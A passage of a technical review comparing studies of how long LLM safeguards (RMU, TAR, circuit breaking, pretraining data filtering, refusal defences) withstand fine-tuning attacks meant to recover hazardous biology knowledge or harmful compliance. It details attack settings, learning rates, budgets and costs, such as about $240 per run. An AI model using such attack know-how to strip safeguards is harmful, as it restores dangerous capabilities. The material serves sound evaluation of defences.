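At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine post-training safeguards still held at the end of the training budget. At five times that rate, RMU and RepNoise lasted only 40 steps. A paper that tested only the lowest rate could truthfully report that RMU withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning.

That figure would also depend on the threshold. The 60% threshold is about 12 points above the unprotected model's starting score, so even that model needs between 10 and 93 steps to reach it. After 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, the RMU model scored 55.8%, above the unprotected model's starting score. If that starting score were the threshold, the same run would count as a successful attack.

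Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods withstands ordinary fine-tuning once the learning rate varies. Some delay remains at the higher rates, but it is tens of steps rather than the hundreds seen at the lowest rate. At the two highest rates, the post-training safeguards added between 3 and 56 steps to the number the unprotected model needed, and TAR still multiplied that number by more than six at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

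The filtered model lasted longest, but Llama is the wrong comparison for it because the same learning rate can be a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered model from scratch alongside an unfiltered baseline, which learns effectively only at learning rates of about 10⁻⁵ or higher. The rate at which the filtered model outlasted the budget is therefore at the bottom of that model's useful range, while the same rate broke every Llama safeguard within about 70 steps.

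Averages over seeds can also hide an early success. GradDiff averages 223 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 248. With three seeds and a limit of 510 steps, this implies that two runs crossed the threshold at around step 80 and the third never did. The attacker's best result is therefore about 80 steps, while the average depends largely on where the researchers stopped the third run.

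The study counts a collapsed model as a success for the defender, so a table entry of 10 steps can mean that the model either recovered the capability or collapsed very quickly. The researchers mark collapses with a symbol. Nearly all of them occur with the researchers' own weight-rescaling method, so a reader who missed the symbols would think that method was the weakest safeguard in the table.

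### Settings that recover nothing from any model

A sweep usually includes some settings that are useless as attacks, and a study needs a rule for recognising them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The paper uses Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's fictional authors, so its results concern invented biographies in a small model, not hazardous knowledge. It compares RMU and NPO with a new method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets to zero a small share of the weights, chosen because they matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It also includes a reference model that was never trained on the removed authors.

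Recovery was measured by extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that reproduces the whole answer from the question alone scores 1. In the learning-rate tests, the attacker trained the model with AdamW for one pass over the removed and retained text together.

| Learning rate | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
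|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU looks like the most durable of the three methods at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁵ it is the least durable by a wide margin. Scores are low again at 10⁻⁴, but because the models are breaking down. Utility, a combined score on the retained material, fell from 0.581 to 0.445 for RMU and from 0.593 to 0.446 for the reference model, which had no safeguard.

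Chen and colleagues discard any setting in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, because a setting that restores nothing in any model can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. The rule depends on the comparison including at least one method that a competent attack is known to break, which here is RMU. If they had tested only new and possibly excellent safeguards, low scores could have meant either that the safeguards worked or that the attack was too weak.

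Another set of tests held the learning rate at 10⁻⁴ and varied the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum, left every model close to its starting score, and Adafactor ruined every model's utility. Adagrad raised RMU's score to 0.597 and NPO's to 0.208 while leaving their utility intact. AdamW at this rate also narrowly fails the paper's own rule, because RMU's score rose by 0.099.

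Chen and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the same learning rate has a different effect with each optimiser. SGD's step sizes scale directly with the gradients, and it usually needs much higher rates than AdamW. A fair comparison would sweep the learning rate separately for each optimiser.

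Rosati and colleagues found the same problem with a larger model and WMDP biology questions. On the ELM-treated Llama model, AdamW reached the 60% threshold in about 25 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Muon, a newer optimiser, ran for 765 steps at the same nominal rate and ended at 29% on average, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ it reached the threshold after about 316 steps. LoRA also needs its own range of learning rates. On GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model without added protection, LoRA took 580 steps at 10⁻⁴ and 193 at 10⁻³, a rate that would probably ruin a model under full fine-tuning.

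### Doubling the budget

The remaining setting is how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues use a check from 2019 guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on testing robustness to adversarial inputs. The evaluator plots the attack's success against the number of iterations, then confirms that doubling the iterations doesn't increase it. If success still rises, the attack stopped too early to show the safeguard's limit. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

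The duration tests by Chen and colleagues show what the check can catch. These used AdamW at 10⁻⁵ on the same TOFU models.

| Passes through the attack text | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

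NPO and FRP both look durable after one pass. The second pass raises both scores, so a researcher who applied the check would keep training, and by the tenth pass both models complete most of the removed answers. FRP's score stays below the other two throughout, so FRP slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

The reference model never saw the removed authors, yet it scores 0.365 after ten passes because the attack text contains the answers and the model memorises them. Some of the recovery in the bottom row must also be memorisation. After five passes the reference model scores only 0.126, so the 0.404 for NPO is better evidence that some knowledge had survived in the weights. The longer an attack trains on text that includes the answers, the more its result reflects how fast the model learns rather than what the safeguard left behind.

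### Cost curves for 72 defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale, to safeguards meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Their step counts don't carry over to filtered or unlearned models because the study measures harmful compliance, not missing knowledge. But the same test applies to those models: whether protection that lasts through a short attack also lasts through a long one.

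Six defences were built on each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Vaccine and VAA train the model to keep refusing when its activations or weights shift a little. The third defence is adapted from NPO-SAM. Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the progress that step makes. CTRAP and SDD aim to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

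The attack fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, in batches of eight, for three passes (3,375 steps). The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. There were 72 runs on defended models, each with 21 checkpoints, and 12 runs on undefended models. At every checkpoint, the StrongREJECT judge model graded answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for usefulness, and a 600-question test measured general ability. The resulting curves plot both scores against the number of tokens the attacker has trained on.

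Across the 72 defended runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs it began to rise during the first pass, over the same range of tokens as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay the return of harmful behaviour but don't prevent it. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

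The ability scores make the exceptions easier to interpret. VAA on Zephyr never exceeded a harmfulness of 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defence had already lowered the model's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest learning rate, then fell back to 0.241 as general ability collapsed. CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse under attack, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the model lost only about an eighth of its ability score.

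These curves are a good but imperfect version of the doubling check. In each run, the learning rate climbs for 337 steps and then declines towards zero. The last 1,818 steps, more than half of the run, therefore contribute only about a quarter of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A curve that flattens there may do so because the learning rate has become too small to change the model much. To double the budget properly, a researcher would start a new run with a schedule planned for twice the length. The study also used only one seed for each setting. It repeated the same examples on every pass, so it shows the effect of more training but not of more data.

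### Searching over attack settings

Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench uses the search tool Optuna to try 40 configurations of each attack on each model. It reports the most harmful result among those that keep the model's loss of ability within a set limit. The attacks include ordinary harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data, and training the model to give in to a particular style of jailbreak prompt. For each of the 21 models tested, at least one of the nine attacks raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

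Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful configuration the search found for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, another form of the high-learning-rate problem. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. A ranking of models by worst-case harmfulness therefore depends partly on how much ability the researchers let the attacked model lose.

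The most direct evidence on how defences rank comes from comparing two strengths of attack. Some of the defences came from papers that assumed weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a reduced LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. They found the strongest version of this attack on the undefended models, then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist it. With this tuning, Booster lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

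Under the weak attack, Booster looks like an outstanding safeguard on Qwen3 and a mediocre one on Llama. Against a new search at full strength, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher on every model, with almost no difference between them. The two attacks differ in data as well as length, so the change can't be attributed to the number of steps alone. But the results show that a large gap between two defences under a weak attack can nearly disappear under a strong one.

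### Whether one fixed attack can rank methods

These searches require a lot of computation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* covers 12 unlearning methods on four language models, or as many as 48 unlearned models for each benchmark. Attacking each of them at five learning rates with three seeds would take 720 runs, and a 40-trial search for each would take 1,920. Chen and colleagues report that their shortest attack took about half an hour on a model with one billion parameters and over an hour on one with 14 billion. TRIAGE already leaves its largest model out of two benchmarks because the tests exceeded the computing budget.

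The argument for using one fixed, low-compute attack is that comparing methods requires only their order, which may be stable even where the step counts are not. The TOFU experiments support this. After discarding the ineffective settings, Chen and colleagues had eight variants of their attack: three learning rates, the Adagrad run and four longer durations. RMU recovered the most and FRP the least in all eight, so any one of them would have produced the same ranking. Rosati and colleagues' WMDP results are broadly similar. At learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, ELM and RMU are always among the first to fail, and TAR and GradDiff are always among the last.

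Researchers can tell which learning rates are effective only by running the sweep. Testing only 5 × 10⁻⁶ on TOFU would have put RMU first instead of last, and testing only 10⁻⁶ on WMDP would have shown RMU, RepNoise and TAR tied at 510 steps. Even among effective learning rates, the order of methods with similar results can change. GradDiff lasts longer than TAR at 5 × 10⁻⁶ but a shorter time at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the variation between seeds is large enough to explain either result.

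There is also little reason to expect one learning rate to suit every model if an unlearning method affects models differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* estimates where a method has changed a model's sensitivity to text on the removed subject, on neighbouring subjects and on unrelated ones, and classifies the method accordingly. The same method can fall into different classes on different models and benchmarks, so the paper treats the class as a joint property of the method, the model and the text. These results are evidence about internal changes, not about recovery under attack.

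Publishing a fixed attack also lets developers optimise against it. Booster's score of 0.07 came from tuning the defence against a known attack with a known budget. It held up in a new search within that weak budget, but not against the full-strength attack. A single attack is enough to screen many methods on one base model if researchers first confirm that it works on an unprotected model and on a safeguard known to be weak. It can't show how many steps a released model will withstand, because that depends on the attacker's best option.

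### Matching the starting points

A ranking can also be wrong because the models start with different scores. One that starts at 20% has to gain more to reach 60% than one that starts at 40%. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this could in theory distort their comparison, but reply that all the earlier methods eventually reach the target, wherever they start. Their results answer the concern better, because the order is the opposite of what starting scores alone would predict. ELM starts lowest, at 20.4%, and is among the quickest to recover, while the filtered model starts highest, at 40.8%, and takes the longest.

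The problem is worse when a study ranks methods by how much the score changes during the attack. Chen and colleagues show this by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The noise lowered the model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and an attack with retain-set text then lowered it to 53.5%. Measured by the change, random noise was more durable than FRP, which went from 42.9% to 41.7%, because the noise had removed almost nothing for the attack to recover. A model that has lost its general abilities can also do well on this measure. GradDiff on Zephyr-7B stayed at 24.6% after the attack, but its MMLU score was 25.5%, about what guessing would give.

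A fairer test compares methods that have forgotten equally well. On TOFU, RMU and FRP began with extraction strengths of 0.056 and 0.062, close to the reference model's 0.060. The attack raised extraction strength by 0.644 for RMU and 0.059 for FRP, a ratio of about eleven. RMU had forgotten slightly more before the attack, so depth of forgetting can't explain the gap.

However, FRP had also damaged the model more, leaving a utility of 0.408 compared with 0.577 for RMU. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the strength of both methods and compared versions with roughly equal utility. On the same forget set, the ratio fell to about two at a utility of 0.52 and about three at 0.45. FRP still recovers less, but much of its apparent advantage had come from the difference in damage. Each of these controls matches only one quantity, so none compares models with both equal forgetting and equal utility.

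## Deep Ignorance and its 10,000-step attack

To make durability easier to compare, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, varying only the text. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on papers about biological threats, a longer attack than any they found in earlier work. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end.

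### The filtered models and their rivals

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Training began with 500 billion tokens of English web text. A final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens from a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer examples. Filtering removes some of the text, so the filtered models trained twice on a small part of what remained to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

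Both filters use a list of 6,178 terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the WMDP biology papers. In a test on labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were not relevant. The filters differ only in the annealing phase, where the strong filter removed 9.4% of the documents. The weak filter removed 5.0% because its classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

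The unfiltered baseline is a fairly weak model, and so is a filtered model that an attacker has brought up to its level. The researchers added extra science to the annealing mixture to get the baseline past 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and stopped training once it passed that mark. It reached 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had far more training, scores 72.4%.

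For comparison, the researchers applied two post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA matrices at six of the model's layers. The training preserves the model's activations on harmless text but turns those on forget-set text until they are at right angles to the original activations, which should remove anything a linear readout could have extracted.

The second safeguard adds latent adversarial training, a method from Sheshadri and colleagues (2024). Before each training step, it searches for changes to the activations that bring the unwanted knowledge back, and the model then learns to suppress that knowledge despite those changes. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared. They left out TAR, which they considered resource-intensive and delicate, citing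 its poor results in re-tests.

EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, lists the models' scores before any attack. Both biology tests exclude WMDP questions that could give misleading results, and on the completion test the model never sees the four options together. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General tests, average |
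|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

Anyone choosing a safeguard from these scores alone would probably pick the last one, because it leaves the model close to chance on both tests. The filtered models are also close to chance on completions, but they score 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, where the strong filter does no better than the weak one.

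The gap an attacker has to close is also narrow, at 7.6 to 9.0 points on multiple choice and 9.6 to 11.9 on completions. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to shift a recovered fraction by 0.1 to 0.2.

### The attack and its result

The attack text was the WMDP biology forget set, which contains about 80,000 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers trained each model on it twice in batches of 16 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 80,000 × 2 ÷ 16 = 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its weights and twice with LoRA. Mixing in ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't make the attack stronger, so they reported only the runs without it.

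O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that every model's biology score rose. With circuit breaking, the score returned to the unfiltered baseline's level after a small amount of training, while the filtered models finished noticeably below it. Circuit breaking failed even when they fine-tuned on harmless text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

Deep Ignorance defines a model as "tamper-resistant" if its score remains below the baseline after the attack, even if the score has risen. If the strongly filtered model had climbed from 24.4% to 35% on the completion test, it would have recovered 89% of the gap to the baseline and still counted as resistant. The paper plots the results after the attack as curves and doesn't list final scores in a table, so readers can rank the models but can't calculate precisely how much of the gap each one recovered.

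The choice of baseline also matters, because the unfiltered model improved under attack too. Rathi and Radford used its score before the attack as the parity line, where the filtered model performs as well as an ordinary release. Its score after the attack is higher, so the filtered model can stay below it more easily. But the score after the attack better measures how much the filter still hinders an attacker, who could also have fine-tuned the unfiltered model.

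O'Brien and colleagues deliberately claim resistance rather than robustness. They hope filtering will be enough against attackers who have little good training data, but they don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on such data.

In a separate test, the researchers attacked the filtered models without changing their weights, by altering the activations at five layers while the model read the question. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but didn't work on completions. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the altered activations helped the model guess among the options without restoring any biology knowledge.

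### From 10,000 steps to a few hundred dollars

The same attack looks large or small depending on the unit.

| Unit | One attack run |
|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 |
| Token positions (10,000 × 16 × 2,048) | about 328 million |
| Tokens actually used | 305 million |
| Training compute, all weights updated | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Share of pretraining compute | about 0.055% |
| Pretraining steps with the same number of tokens | about 73 |
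| Processor time | 34 H200-hours |
| Cost at $7 an hour | about $240 |

The 328 million positions exceed the 305 million tokens by about 7%, probably because some sequences were shorter than 2,048 tokens. The attack's share of pretraining compute is valid only if both counts use the same FLOP formula. O'Brien and colleagues measured their pretraining at about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the standard six, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Dividing the attack's theoretical count by that measured total would give 0.04%, which understates the attack's share.

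The attack was very small when measured in pretraining steps. Each pretraining step processed 4,194,304 tokens, 128 times as many as an attack step. Pretraining and annealing together took about 131,000 steps, and the attack used as many tokens as 73 of those steps.

That comparison is also biased, because the attack made 10,000 updates from those tokens, while pretraining would have made about 73. Pretraining's peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the attack's. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is 0.2 for the attack, if its learning rate stayed constant, and about 0.02 for 73 pretraining steps at the peak rate. The attack could therefore have moved the weights about nine times as far as pretraining could have with the same number of tokens.

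The project's budget gives a rough hourly price for computing. All the pretraining ran under a compute contract worth $476,000. The released models represent four runs of the 500-billion-token phase and eight of the 50-billion-token phase, which would take about 68,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors at the reported speed, at about $7 an hour. The true price was probably lower, since any failed or unreleased runs would spread the same money over more hours. At $7 an hour, one attack run would cost about $240 and all four runs on a model just under $1,000, though these figures are only a guide because the attack used the newer H200.

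The real cost may be much lower. At the speed of the pretraining runs, training on 305 million tokens would take about nine processor-hours, or $60. The paper's wording also allows that the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four runs together, which would give the same figure for each run.

### Earlier attack budgets

O'Brien and colleagues claim that no one had tested a safeguard this hard, and they support the claim by listing the budgets of ten earlier papers. Those papers used fine-tuning attacks to try to bring out dual-use biology knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters. They include work by Qi, Tamirisa, Łucki, Fan, Qian, Muhamed and their colleagues. The last column below is the number of sequences processed, which is batch size times steps.

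| Paper | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
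| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Łucki and colleagues rank second by steps but seventh by sequences, because they updated the weights after every example. Tamirisa and colleagues rise from sixth by steps to joint second by sequences. The *Deep Ignorance* attack is the largest in every column except batch size, but its lead over the next paper shrinks from 3.3 times by steps to 2.5 times by sequences and 1.5 times by distinct examples. The list doesn't include sequence length, so the ranking by tokens could be different again.

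The products are also uncertain because the list gives each paper's maxima separately, and the largest batch may come from a different experiment than the longest run. If the 500-step attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues used batches of 64, they processed 32,000 sequences rather than 64,000.

Their entry is too low in another respect. Their revised paper includes a 1,000-step attack on the biology safeguard, and in the first version they claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. With batches of 32, a 5,000-step attack would process 160,000 sequences, the same number as the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

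An attack may also need less training than its budget allows, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Łucki and colleagues tested up to 3,000 steps, but ten examples were enough to restore most of what RMU had removed. An attack paper may have a small budget because the safeguard failed quickly, whereas a defence paper needs a large one to support its claim. The list therefore shows how much training each group tried, not how long the safeguards lasted. It also omits OpenAI's extensive fine-tuning tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models, for which it published no step counts.

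### What "over an order of magnitude" means

Deep Ignorance claims in its abstract that filtering outperforms post-training safeguards "by over an order of magnitude". This refers to how long the safeguards last, so the modest lead in attack budget doesn't contradict it.

The comparison within the study is good evidence for the claim because all the models share one architecture and training recipe and went through the same attack. If the circuit-broken models returned to the baseline within 1,000 steps, the filtered models lasted at least ten times as long. The true ratio could be much larger, because the filtered models hadn't reached the baseline when the attack stopped.

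The comparison with other published safeguards is weaker because the attacks on them used other models, data and thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers undid post-training methods in several hundred steps or fewer.

Even a large ratio can correspond to a small difference in cost. At $7 an hour, 100 steps of this attack cost about $2.40 and 10,000 steps cost $240. Few people who can run the shorter attack would be unable to afford the longer one. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" and say that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the code and expertise to run more. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data, not paying for processors.

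The advantage may also be limited to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned each model for 1,218 steps on harmful requests and answers, then rated how much harmful help it gave on a scale from 0 to 1. After full fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 0.55 and the filtered one 0.56. After fine-tuning with LoRA, they scored 0.54 and 0.57.

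Filtering gave no protection when the attack targeted a willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can acquire a general tendency like this without precise information, while scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the models were small and differed from the main ones in more than the topic filtered out.

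### Whether a stronger attack would have worked

O'Brien and colleagues write that they tuned their attacks to be as strong as possible, but that other attacks would probably still bring out more of the unwanted information. The most obvious change that might strengthen the fine-tuning attack is a different learning rate, since they describe the attack at only one rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and mention no sweep.

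That rate is within these models' useful range for full fine-tuning. It is probably too low for LoRA, since the LoRA attacks on GPT-OSS-20B were still slow at five times that rate and about three times faster at 50 times that rate.

The published curves show the mean of all four runs. If the two LoRA runs had little effect, they pulled the average down and made every safeguard look more durable than it was against full fine-tuning. The shaded band around each curve shows how much the runs varied, but it doesn't identify the attacker's best run, which determines how much effort an attacker needs.

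A learning-rate warmup might also have helped. In a side experiment that added false biology to the training data, the researchers found that warmup stabilised the attack and made it slightly more successful, but they mention it only for those models. Qi and colleagues had already found that a longer warmup made attacks on TAR much more reliable.

The WMDP papers seem to have been a strong choice of attack text. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning attack with the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had scored as most relevant. After 150 million tokens, the WMDP papers had raised biology scores more than these documents had, especially on completions. The comparison covered only the unfiltered and weakly filtered models.

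But the attack restored only a small fraction of the data that the filter had removed. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter deleted about 47 billion tokens, and the roughly 150 million distinct tokens in the attack are 0.3% of that. Many of the deleted documents were irrelevant, so the attack restored a larger share of the useful data. The researchers expect the WMDP papers to lose much of their advantage over the filtered documents if an attacker has all the removed text.

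An attacker who can put the information in the prompt may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers. The filtered models scored near chance on the questions alone, but almost as well as the baseline when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter blocked this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with the abstract. The paper adds that someone who already has such documents could read them directly, so the model's extra help may be limited.

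Rosati, Zeng and colleagues independently attacked the strongly filtered model in a learning-rate sweep. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model lasted an average of 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000. That was only two to six times as long as post-training safeguards such as TAR and ELM lasted on Llama at the same rate.

If those runs stopped because they reached the 60% threshold, not because the model was damaged, they raised the filtered model's score above the unfiltered baseline's 52.8% in about an eightieth of the steps that *Deep Ignorance* tested.

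A learning rate 1.5 times as high is unlikely to explain such a difference by itself. The tests differ too. The model's starting score in the sweep, 40.8%, is close to its 39.9% on the full WMDP set, and other models could answer about a third of that set without seeing the question. But those shortcuts can't account for everything. Even if the model got all of those questions right, it would need about 41% on the rest to reach 60% overall, up from 34.7% before the attack and close to the unfiltered baseline's 43.2%.

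The training text may account for much of the rest, since models usually improve faster on multiple-choice questions when trained on similar questions than when trained on research papers. If the runs did end at 60%, 126 steps is an upper limit on the effort needed to reach that score on those questions. The 10,000 steps are a lower limit only on the effort needed to reach the unfiltered baseline by fine-tuning on the WMDP papers at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

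## Fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unfiltered model

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored below the unfiltered baseline when the attack stopped, so O'Brien and colleagues could not say how much more training would have closed the gap. Other researchers have trained until the gap closed and reported how much training that took, but they used much smaller models, of at most 1.8 billion parameters, and measured the gap by loss on text instead of answers to questions.

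### Parity as a finishing line

Under the parity rule, the attack is finished when the protected model matches the unfiltered baseline's loss on held-out text about the removed subject, which means text that the attacker never trains on:

tokens to parity = the smallest T at which loss(protected model after T tokens) ≤ loss(unfiltered baseline)

Most unlearning studies instead fix the number of fine-tuning tokens, run the attack to the end and report a score. This can give a different impression of the same models than measuring the tokens needed to match the baseline, because loss falls quickly at the start of fine-tuning and then more slowly. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.00, and two protected models have losses of 3.05 and 3.10 after a million tokens of fine-tuning. Their protection looks almost equally weak. But if the first model reaches 3.00 after two million tokens and the second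 after ten million, the attacker needs five times as many tokens for the second.

If the attack reaches parity, measuring to that point also gives the number of tokens needed, whereas a fixed budget often gives only a lower bound. The drawback is that the result is very sensitive to errors in the baseline's loss when the attacked model's loss is falling slowly near the end of the run. If that loss is falling by 0.01 per million tokens at parity, an error of 0.02 in the baseline's loss changes the result by two million tokens.

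*DETER* (2026) also uses medical papers and, like Rathi and Radford, the learning rate that gives parity in the fewest tokens. A filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters reached parity after only about 0.1 million tokens.

### Three ways to filter medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. They compared three filters. One of them, document filtering, drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical, about 18% of the total. This also removes a lot of non-medical text, because only about half of the tokens on the dropped pages were medical. Many of the remaining pages still mention medicine in passing, since only 23% of all pages contain no medical tokens.

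The other two filters work on single tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical papers from the PubMed archive, in batches of 40,960 tokens. They also applied the unlearning method RMU to the unfiltered models, using PubMed papers as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

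The paper's introduction says that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning, but this is true only of token removal. Dividing the ratios shows that a model trained with token removal needs more than four times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model as a loss-masked one, and almost nine times as many as a document-filtered one. Rathi and Radford had suspected that loss masking might let a model form useful representations of medical words just from having them in its input. The gap between the two token filters fits that suspicion, because an attacker who fine-tunes the removal model probably has to train it to represent medical text as well as to generate it.

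*Deep Ignorance* used document filtering, which outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten, a much stronger result than a factor of 1.5. Medicine appears on ordinary web pages far more often than research on biological threats does, so more of it probably got past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their keyword list to miss as little as possible, while Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to balance missed text against text removed by mistake.

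Even the factor of 13 depends on which post-training method is used for comparison. In the learning-rate sweeps by Rosati and colleagues, RMU was one of the first safeguards to fail, and TAR lasted almost three times as long as RMU at the highest learning rate. If a similar difference held for medicine, the best post-training method would outlast document filtering and roughly match loss masking, but no one has run that comparison on these models.

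For two of the six sizes, 224 million and 1.03 billion parameters, the selected learning rate was 10⁻³, the highest that Rathi and Radford tried, so those models might have reached parity with fewer tokens at a higher rate. They also list only one rate for each size, although the fastest rate for an RMU model may not be the fastest for a filtered one.

The same paper reports that token removal caused a "7000× compute slowdown" on medicine at 1.8 billion parameters, and document filtering a slowdown of about 30 times. These figures compare pretraining runs, so the first means that an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute would have the same medical loss as the token-removal model. They don't measure durability, because an attacker starts with a model already trained on English and a great deal of science, and doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. By the pretraining measure,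 token removal is over 200 times as effective as document filtering, but it made the attack only about nine times as long.

### How the cost changes with model size

Rathi and Radford report the compute an attacker needs at each model size as a share of pretraining compute. This share falls as models grow, for RMU and for all three filters.

An attack can use a smaller share of pretraining compute on a larger model without needing less text or compute. The models are compute-optimal, so their training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 20 tokens for each. The smallest model would then see about 1.2 billion tokens and the largest about 36 billion. If an attack needs exactly one million tokens at every size, its share of pretraining compute drops from 0.08% to 0.003%, a factor of 30, even though attacking the largest model takes 30 times as many FLOPs as attacking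 the smallest. The attacker needs fewer tokens for the largest model than for the smallest only if the share falls by more than a factor of 30.

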